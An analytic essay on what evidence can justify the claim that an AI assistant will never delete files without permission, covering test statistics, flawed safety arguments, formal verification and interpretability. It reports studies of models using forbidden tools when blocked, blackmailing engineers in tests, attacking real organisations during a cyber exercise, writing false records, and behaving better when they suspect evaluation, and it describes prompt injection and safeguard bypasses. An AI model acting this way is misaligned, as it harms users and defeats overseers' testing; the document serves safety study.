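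Suppose a company tests its assistant only in short sessions, where it never deletes files without permission. One customer task in ten is a long session, and the assistant deletes files without permission in one of every 1,000 of those. Over 10 million customer tasks, that makes about 1,000 deletions. If the company runs 10 million tests and sees no deletions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three expected deletions over the same number of customer tasks. A billion such tests would lower the limit to 0.03, but customers would still have about 1,000 deletions. Running more of the same tests reduces only the error due to chance, and the estimate is wrong here because the tests leave out long sessions.

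### The ceiling

The company usually can't be sure whether its tests are representative, so it has to give that a probability too. Suppose that after seeing the clean record, it is 90% sure that they are. If they are, enough clean tests can bring the probability of "never" as close to 1 as anyone likes. If they aren't, they provide no evidence about customers' tasks, and we can suppose that the claim then has an even chance of being true. The probability of the claim therefore can't exceed

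0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

More generally, let *r* be the probability that the tests are representative and *h* the probability that the claim is true if they aren't. The ceiling is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*h* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)

| Chance that the tests are representative | Ceiling if *h* is 10% | Ceiling if *h* is 50% | Ceiling if *h* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
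| 99.9% | 99.91% | 99.95% | 99.99% |

The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula. The photographer with a threshold of 99.9% needed 9.1 million clean tests when the alternative was a failure rate of one in a million. With a 10% doubt about the tests, and an even chance that the claim is true if that doubt is right, the same 9.1 million tests give the claim a probability of 94.9%. More tests of the same kind can add at most 0.1 percentage points. To reach 99.9%, the photographer's doubt about the tests would have to be 0.2% or less.

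The 90% must be the company's estimate after seeing the results, because a perfect record can be a reason to suspect the tests. Imagine 1,000 companies, each testing one assistant, and suppose 900 of them use representative tests. In both groups, one assistant in ten never deletes files without permission. A very long series of representative tests would catch every flawed assistant, so only 90 of the 900 would pass. If the other 100 companies use tests that any assistant would pass, all 100 will have clean records, though only ten of their assistants are sound. The claim is then true for 100 of the 190 companies with clean records, or 53%. The share with unrepresentative tests is also 53% among these 190, up from 10% among all 1,000. A company that, before testing, thought "never" was unlikely to be true should inspect its tests if the record is perfect.

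### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to safety arguments in general. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability if the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the argument's being sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)P(not *A*)

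Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A smaller figure in the report would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would lower the total risk in the example by only 0.1%.

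*Probing the Improbable* uses particle colliders as its main case. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven might create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. In 1999 physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. Their argument had around 30 steps. A one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw, which is more than a million times the risk they calculated.

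The argument did have a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. Nobody could live to observe the destruction of their own planet, so observers would find that their planet had survived however dangerous such collisions were. The corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still held. This is why the formula needs a figure for how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues regard as the hardest figure to estimate.

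A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. A 2008 analysis argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would decay quickly. It added that even if they didn't, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge, and that even if they could, the survival of certain dense stars limited the danger. If the company had another argument for "never" that was also 90% likely to be sound, and the two arguments' failures were independent, the chance that both failed would be 1%. The ceiling would rise from 95% to 99.5%. Another 10,000 tests from the same team wouldn't count as a second argument, because they would probably leave out the same tasks.

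Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous. But there are several plausible ways for an AI model to behave worse in use than in tests.

### Tasks that the tests left out

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, tested seven models with publicly available weights. In one experiment, the models worked on simulated tasks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each task came with a normal tool and a risky tool that the instructions warned against. In some runs the normal tool worked after a retry, and in others it failed permanently. The models used the risky tool more often after a permanent failure in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and field, and less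 often in none, though only about half of the differences were statistically clear.

In the cybersecurity task, DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the risky tool when the normal tool recovered from a fault, but it used the risky tool in 42 of 102 runs (41%) when the fault was permanent. About 100 clean runs give a 95% upper limit of roughly 3% on the failure rate, but here that limit was valid only for tasks with a temporary fault.

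The permanent failure left no permitted way to finish the task, and most office work is less extreme. But a file assistant could face the same situation if a customer asked it to free ten gigabytes by deleting only temporary files, and only two gigabytes of those existed. Suppose one customer task in 10,000 is like this, and the assistant deletes other files in 41% of them. It would delete files without permission in about 410 of every 10 million tasks, yet 10,000 tests drawn at random from customers' tasks would have a 66% chance of finding no such deletions. The company should therefore create tasks like this for testing and adjust the measured failure rate for how rare they are in customers' work.

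It's hard to guess which test conditions will reveal misbehaviour. Qi and colleagues found that raising the stakes didn't shift models' behaviour in a consistent direction, though testers might expect it to make them misbehave. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, discovered by accident that an impossible task can lead a model to cheat. It had mistakenly set up a hacking test with no solution, and the model tried to get into the institute's own systems by running code on an outside service.

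### Users who search for failures

A failure rate for ordinary requests means little if someone chooses requests to cause a failure. Suppose one ordinary request in a billion makes the assistant delete a folder. Ten million customer tasks have only a 1% chance of including such a request. But an attacker who discovers one can use it repeatedly and publish it for others. The attacker doesn't have to be a customer. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them when it reads the text.

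According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute had tested by late 2025 had safeguards that could still be bypassed. Between two generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a general method of doing so rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, which is substantial progress but still too little time to deter an attacker.

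The company could pay skilled testers to try to make the assistant delete files, and report how long they tried. If they spent 1,000 hours without success, and we assume that successes come at a steady rate, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that such testers would succeed less than once in 333 hours on average. This result supports a claim about attackers with a few hours, but it gives little assurance about a group with thousands of hours or a method that none of the testers knew.

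### New versions and new tools

Chambers's rule that any change to a system invalidates its earlier record is too strict, but changes that look minor can matter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. The vast majority of those models' training in good behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. This had been enough for models that people used mostly for chat, but not once the models could act through tools.

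In one of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A company makes the same change when it builds its file assistant on someone else's model and sells the assistant under its own brand.

Keeping the last stage of training the same doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical final training in good behaviour could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on earlier. The effect of changing a tool can also be hard to predict. When Qi and colleagues made the risky tool easier to call by removing the details a model had to supply, models used it more in nine of the 14 biology and chemistry comparisons but less in five of the seven cybersecurity comparisons.

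These risks accumulate with each update if the claim covers "the assistant" rather than one fixed version. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a new way to delete files, ten updates have an 18% chance of introducing at least one.

### When the model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The test was part of the pre-release testing behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

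A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. Qi and colleagues measured how much awareness of a test changes behavior by telling models in some runs that they were in an evaluation. In a record-keeping task with tools, the average share of false or misleading records fell from 32.4% to 25.4% when models were told. If every model knew it was in a test and none suspected one in use, the tests would understate the rate of such records by about a fifth. Few of the individual differences were statistically clear. But the effect could be larger than measured, because some models may have suspected a test without being told.

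An effect of that size would hardly matter to the file assistant's makers, who could raise their upper limit by about a quarter. The greater danger is a model that never does the forbidden thing when it suspects a test. Suppose the assistant suspects a test in 95% of the company's 10,000 runs and behaves perfectly in all of those. Only the other 500 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions is 0.6%, not 0.03%, which would allow 60,000 deletions in 10 million tasks instead of 3,000.

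The company also can't assume that the model didn't suspect a test just because it wrote nothing about one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a further model to reconstruct the activity from the description. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which its internal activity indicated that it believed it was being evaluated, although its text didn't mention this. Such methods can reveal some hidden suspicion, but they don't yet fully explain what happens inside a model.

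Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

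Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss a failure because the model "knew" that nothing was real. The incident supports this advice, since a model that wrongly takes real people for simulated ones can do the same in ordinary use. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Only improved training would suggest that customers will see the better behaviour too.

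### Does trained behaviour carry over?

If training reliably taught a model to behave well everywhere, gaps in the tests would matter less. Kutasov and colleagues looked for such training using *honeypots*, fictional situations where acting unethically would help a model reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in them 22% of the time.

Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant resisted the temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. Just 3 million tokens of very different examples, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice in an ordinary chat, worked as well. Advising someone in a chat is very different from acting alone with tools, so this is good evidence that behaviour can carry over to different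 situations. Sonnet 4 also couldn't have learned about the test in its original training, which came before Anthropic published the scenario.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark left out of the training, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

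But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, training on situations like the honeypots lowered the honeypot score without improving the results of separate audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

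These findings are compatible, because some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Developers have found out which ones by trying them. If they knew in advance what carries over and how far, they would have the kind of local fact about their subject that Norton thinks an induction depends on. Even the successes are far from the one-in-a-million rate that the file assistant's makers need. A drop from 22% to 1% is a large improvement, but 1% is still 10,000 times too high.

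A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if the company trained its model on tasks like the tests, because the results then improve whether or not behaviour elsewhere does. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

### What would show that the tests are representative?

The company could compare its tests with actual use, starting with harmless mistakes that happen often enough to count. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check for disasters, testing whether the same theory correctly predicts smaller, more common ones. Suppose the assistant puts 200 documents in the wrong folder during the 10,000 tests. Misplacing 210 in the first 10,000 customer tasks would be well within the range of chance, but misplacing 500 would mean that customers' tasks clearly differ from the tests in some way that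 matters.

Suppose the company is 90% sure that the tests are representative before it compares the two counts. Suppose also that the counts would match 95% of the time if the tests are representative and 20% of the time if they aren't. A match would then raise the company's confidence in the tests from 90% to 97.7%, and the ceiling on "never" from 95% to 98.9%. No number of additional clean tests could raise that ceiling. But misplaced documents and deleted folders may have different causes, so a match on misplaced documents is weaker evidence about deletions. If the counts would match 60% of the time even when the tests were unrepresentative for deletions, the ceiling would rise only to 96.7%.

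With customers' consent, the company could also copy a random sample of their tasks and folders and test the assistant on the copies, where a deletion would do no harm. It could then train a program to tell these tasks from the ones its staff had written. If the program sorted 1,000 new examples, half of each kind, and got about 500 right, it would have found no obvious difference. More than about 530 correct answers would be hard to explain by luck, and would suggest that the two kinds differ in ways a model might also use to recognise a test. This check wouldn't reveal a difference that affects one task in a million, and customers who agree to share their folders may not be typical.

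The company could also change one condition at a time, as Qi and colleagues did, and see whether the results change. For example, it could block the permitted route, lengthen the session, rename the assistant, or tell the model that it is being tested. If the model behaved equally well in every case, that would be better evidence than the same number of tests under one condition. The evidence would be stronger still if outsiders who had never seen the training data chose the conditions, because they would be less likely to choose ones the model had already practised.

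Finally, the company could release the assistant first to customers who keep backups. It would need to check their disks against the backups, because people don't always notice that a file is missing. By the rule of three, 100,000 tasks without a deletion would put an upper limit of 0.003% on the failure rate, or 300 deletions in 10 million tasks. Ten million laboratory tests without a deletion would give a limit 100 times lower, but only if the tests were representative. The early customers' tasks are real, so the company would have to worry only about how other customers and later versions will differ.

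## Can a proof or a known mechanism justify "never"?

The upper limit on the failure rate stays above zero no matter how many early tasks finish without a deletion. The company might have better grounds for saying "never" if it used a mechanism that makes deletion impossible, such as a block in the operating system.

### Taking away the power to delete

An operating system keeps a record of which accounts may change which files and checks every command against it. If the assistant runs under an account that can only read the photographer's folders, it can't delete the pictures, whether the model misreads a request, happens to sample a bad token or obeys instructions hidden in a document. Suppose the photographer is 99.9% sure that this block works and covers every route to the files. The claim that the assistant will never delete the pictures then has a probability of at least 99.9%, without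 any tests of the model. Reaching that figure by testing took 9.1 million clean tests, even with a perfect grader and representative tests.

The block supports a claim about the whole system but not about the model, which may still issue a delete command on one task in 100. That would matter if a customer switched the block off, or if another company put the same model into a product without one. The block also helps measure the model's tendencies, because the log of refused commands records failures that did no harm. Twelve refused deletions in 10,000 tasks would put the model's own failure rate at about one in 830.

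Read-only access would stop this assistant from doing its job, which includes renaming and editing files. On Linux and macOS, a program that can rename the files in a folder can normally delete them too, because both actions change the folder's list of names. Renaming a file can also overwrite another file that already has the new name, and a program that can edit a document can empty it. The company would therefore need a small program between the assistant and the disk to block deletions the user hadn't approved, block renames that would overwrite another file, and save a copy before every edit. To prevent a loss like PocketOS's, the company would also have to keep the assistant from accessing passwords for online services.

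Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its AI components. For example, engineers can define a collision, but nobody can define exactly what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian.

The gatekeeper could have bugs, but it is small enough for engineers to prove properties of it. The best-known precedent is seL4, an operating system core that controls what each program can access. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, and the proof that it works correctly took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years.

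### Proving something about a neural network

To prove something about the model itself, researchers have to start from its weights. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets an exact specification. Developers of tools that do this for neural networks have competed every year since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent contest. Each problem gives a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. For example, the network might read handwritten digits, and the range might be every image that differs from a particular 7 by at most a small amount in each pixel. The tool has to prove that the network reads all of these images as a 7, or find one it misreads.

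There are too many such images to try one by one, so the tools calculate with ranges. Suppose a tiny network takes a number *x* between −1 and 1 and produces a risk score. One neuron outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs −*x* if *x* is negative and 0 otherwise. The score is their sum, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges shows only that the score is between 0 and 2. That range is too loose, because the two neurons can't both output 1.

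*Branch and bound* can tighten the result by splitting the problem into cases. The first neuron outputs 0 when *x* is negative and the second outputs 0 when *x* is positive, so the score is at most 1 in both cases. *Linear bound propagation* reaches the same limit without splitting by writing each neuron's limit as a formula in *x*. The first neuron never exceeds (1 + *x*)/2 and the second never exceeds (1 − *x*)/2. The sum of these limits is 1 because *x* cancels out.

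The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines both methods. Both get harder to apply as networks grow, because the bounds usually loosen from layer to layer and there are more cases to split into. If 50 neurons could each be on or off, there are up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion.

The competition's problems include aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only 300 neurons each. One standard property is that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. This is a universal claim, since it covers a whole region of flight conditions. Other problems use VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but cover only small changes to particular images. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an anonymous and undated overview, puts the limit of formal verification at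 about a million neurons in specialised cases, which is at best a rough guide. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights.

Language models are hard to prove things about for reasons besides their size. It is hard to say which range of prompts a proof should cover. A small change to an image doesn't change its subject, but adding "don't" before "delete" reverses a request, and a paraphrase can change every word while keeping the meaning. An agent also runs its model many times in one session, and each command's result becomes part of the next input. If the model samples its words, the proof could usually only put an upper limit on the probability of a deletion.

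Verification tools make mistakes too. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for no answer, and deducts 150 for a wrong one. By the formula for the acceptance threshold, a tool should answer only if its answer is more than 93.75% likely to be right.

Rounding is one source of error, because many tools' proofs assume exact numbers while computers round them. In 2026 the organisers reran every claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking the condition but didn't break it, the tool that found the example kept its points, but the example couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that although this makes borderline verdicts repeatable, they still depend on the software. A company whose servers round differently under different loads, as in Thinking Machines' experiment, would have the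 same problem with a proof about its model.

### Writing down what must not happen

Verification tools need an exact condition, and Dalrymple and colleagues explain why "causes no harm" is hard to turn into one. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on what happens after the person reads it, so the specification would need a detailed description of the world. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it *believes* to be harmful would avoid the need for that description, but nobody can reliably tell what a model believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, but a system strongly optimized to meet the substitute may do so without avoiding the harm.

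"Deletes a file" is much easier to define than "harms a person", but "without permission" is still hard to define. A customer who types "clear out the junk in Downloads" has permitted some deletions, but no formula can determine which ones. The company could define permission as a click on a box that lists every file to be deleted, then prove that the assistant deletes nothing without that click. But a photographer who approves a list of 400 names without reading it could still lose the wedding pictures, even though the proof is valid. If the company trained the assistant to finish tasks quickly, it might even learn to present longer lists, because people approve those without looking.

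### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI systems to provide a *quantitative guarantee* of safety, either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. For the file assistant, the world model would describe the disk, the operating system and any connected services, and the specification would forbid losing a file without a click.

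They grade verifiers from level 0 to level 10. The company's 10,000 tests would be at level 1 or 2, and a strong guarantee requires level 8 or above. They use bridges to show what theory can add to experience. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The world model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the chance of an error is at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a system with a proof will keep to its specification with a probability of at least

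(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If each task is one step and *ε* is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of no deletions over 10 million tasks is only 0.005%. To guarantee 95%, *ε* must be no more than about one in 195 million, the same failure rate the company would otherwise have needed 580 million tests to demonstrate. The real probability could be far higher than the guarantee, because most errors in the world model wouldn't lead to a deletion. But relying on the guarantee requires knowing the assistant's surroundings as well as the company would otherwise have had to know the assistant itself.

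Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, doubts that anyone can know physical conditions well enough for a proof to justify "never". NASA engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs wouldn't make the Perseverance lander's software fail on its way to Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

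Dickson expects the gap to be wider for the most serious AI threats. Proving that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates the shortfall at something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

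A reader replied to Dickson that nobody had proposed to simulate whole bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which is a much narrower guarantee. That is a fair answer about DNA, although such a machine might still make a pathogen that nobody had thought to exclude. But their examples also include a household robot that ensures "no harm comes to humans", and Dickson's objection fully applies to that robot.

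Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This second answer is less convincing, because the system would only need to predict one route to harm accurately, while a proof of safety has to cover every route.

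Most of these objections barely apply to the file assistant, because files and folders are already symbols that follow rules engineers wrote. But customers still can't easily tell whether the machine described in a proof is the one they are using. Hardware can also fail to follow these rules. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the contents of the next row, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses.

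### Proofs have become cheaper

Dickson predicted that AI would probably help with the proofs themselves, but would give major help with such guarantees only once it was far beyond human ability. AI was soon helping with proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs suits language models unusually well, because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The gatekeeper program would be a good candidate for the same kind of proof.

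As proofs become easier to produce, choosing what to prove matters more. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the company's software for building agents into a formal language, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They welcome the result but warn that a checked proof covers only the description of the code and the specification it uses. If a model left Python out of its description of the file assistant's harness, the assistant could still delete files through Python even if the proof were flawless.

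There has also been progress on verifying which model is running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a developer commit to one model in advance and then prove cryptographically that this model produced each reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the extra computation at 70 to 95 times the normal amount, which would add about four dollars to a task that costs five cents to run. The proof would assure a customer that the model is the one the company tested, but not that it is safe.

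### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute. Unless every program has such a property or none does, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. Some writers argue that this makes it impossible to verify an AI system's safety.

A similar argument shows that no checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. Suppose one existed. We could take any program that deletes nothing and add a line at the end that deletes a file. The new program would delete a file if and only if the original finishes. The checker could therefore tell us whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

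This rules out a single checker that works for every program, but we can still prove things about a particular program. A program that adds two numbers and stops will never delete a file. A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes returning "don't know", as the competition's tools do when they run out of time. The company could then refuse to run any command that its checker didn't approve. For example, the checker might approve commands that copy a file to an unused name and reject every Python script. Rejecting many harmless scripts would make the assistant less useful, but every command the assistant ran would be safe.

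Rice's theorem is even less of an obstacle for a single step of a language model, which processes a limited amount of text with a fixed amount of arithmetic. In principle, someone could check every possible prompt. Nobody ever will, because there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of only 100 tokens, but the obstacle is the amount of computation, which better methods can reduce. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the case the theorem describes, which is a good reason to verify the gatekeeper rather than everything the agent might write.

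### Looking inside the model

A universal claim would also be easier to support if researchers understood how the model produces its behaviour. *Provably Safe AI* gives a simple example, a network that had learned to add numbers. Researchers automatically extracted its method as Python code and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. The proof covers only the code, so anyone who keeps using the network must also show that it always agrees with the code. They could avoid this by using the code instead.

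Nobody has extracted such a program from a large language model. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain models' mechanisms completely, but in December 2026 Lindsey reported that this was difficult and that the team now favoured work that could improve safety within 18 months. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words have done better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Developers need these tools more than before because newer models' written reasoning reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

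A monitor of this kind could make deletions rarer without justifying "never". If the model attempted 1,000 unauthorised deletions in 10 million tasks and the monitor stopped 95% of them, 50 would still go through. Partial understanding of the model is more useful for refuting the claim than for proving it. Finding a mechanism that would make the model delete the home directory in 2032 would refute the claim, but researchers who had explained 99% of the model and found nothing could have missed such a mechanism in the other 1%.

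Interpretability can also reintroduce the problem it was meant to solve, generalising from observed cases. Suppose researchers examine 10,000 deletions, find the same internal feature active before each one, and switch it off. If they conclude that this prevents all deletions, they are assuming that the unexamined ones depend on that feature too.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an approach that tries to avoid such assumptions. A method counts as *mechanistic* only if it derives everything from the weights and never assumes that the unseen behaviour of a model, or of any part of it, resembles the behaviour already seen. Winer concedes that this isn't yet a clear definition. The method also needs a description of the inputs the model will receive, and developers mostly know those from a sample of past inputs. So even if the Alignment Research Center could calculate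 exactly how the assistant responds to any given mix of tasks, the company would still be assuming that its customers' future tasks will resemble their past ones.

### Checking the premises

A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, so someone who doubts the conclusion has to examine the premises. If the company proved that its gatekeeper never allows a file to disappear without the user's approval, the proof would depend on at least five premises.

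| Premise | How it could be false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal description matches the program | It leaves out the Python route | Give both the same commands and compare the results |
| The specification covers what customers care about | It allows the assistant to empty a file | Ask outsiders to find losses that it permits |
| Every command passes through the gatekeeper | The assistant finds a password for a cloud service | Pay testers to get around it |
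| The customer's computer is set up as described | The customer gives the assistant administrator rights | Check the settings whenever the assistant starts |
| The hardware and the proof checker work | A memory chip changes a stored value | Use error-correcting memory and a second checker |

If the company is 99% sure of each premise and the premises are independent, there is about a 95% chance that all five are true. If it is 99.9% sure of each, the chance is 99.5%. This is the same multiplication that undermined the chemist's 15 readings, but the number of premises doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Under Laplace's rule, a claim about 10 million tasks needs 1,000 times as many clean tests as a claim about 10,000. A proof can cover either number with the same five premises as long as they stay true, though an operating system update could make one of them false.

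The photographer wanted 99.9%, which would require the company to be about 99.98% sure of each premise. It may be easier to add a separate backup. If there is a 0.5% chance that a premise is false and an independent 5% chance that the backup fails, the chance of both is 0.025%. The photographer could then be more than 99.9% sure of keeping the pictures, but the backup would not make it any more likely that the assistant never deletes them.

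## What do developers and regulators claim, and would a weaker claim do?

A company with a proven gatekeeper could say "never" about its whole product. Developers of large models claim much less in their *system cards*, the documents that describe a new model's tests and results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 contain typical examples. The table sorts these examples and OpenAI's phrase about GPT-6 Astra by the four readings of "never".

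| Published wording | What it is about | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" | Ways past Opus 5.5's safeguards | No failure seen |
| "did not find any instances of sandbagging" | Mythos 5.1 deliberately doing badly on tasks | No failure seen |
| "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" | Certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 | Bounded failure rate |
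| "low" | Risk of catastrophe from Opus 5.5 acting against its developer's intentions | Bounded failure rate, without the number |
| "significantly less likely" | Destructive actions by GPT-6 Astra | None, because it only compares models |

None of these phrases means that failure is impossible or that no failures will happen in use. The one with a number gives a rate per completion (a single reply), and an agent may need dozens of completions to finish a task. If each file task took 50 completions, and one completion in 10,000 included an unwanted action, up to 0.5% of tasks would be affected, or 50,000 in 10 million.

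### How low is "low"?

In April 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from its models "very low, but higher than for previous models". The summary of the card for its next large model, Claude Mythos 5, first gave the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low", to match the body of the document. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. By September, the rating for Opus 5.5 was "low". Readers can see that the rating went up, but not how much the risk grew.

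Words like these can also cover very different numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a scale for its own reports in which "very unlikely" means any probability up to 10%. A company that used the phrase in that sense about deletions in its first year could believe the chance was as high as one in ten.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to what engineers call a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One of the eight main claims in its argument about misalignment is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that the models probably don't have bad aims that show up everywhere and nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments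 with deliberately bad training and a review of how the models were trained each make it "somewhat unlikely".

Whether the four lines of evidence add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%, and treats each figure as the probability given that line of evidence alone. If the four lines are independent, together they lower the probability to 1.8%. If they all rest on the same observation, such as good behaviour by models that knew someone was watching, the combined evidence is little stronger than a single line, and the probability stays near 20%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that evaluation awareness may be "more prevalent than we believe", which would weaken at least two of the four lines at once.

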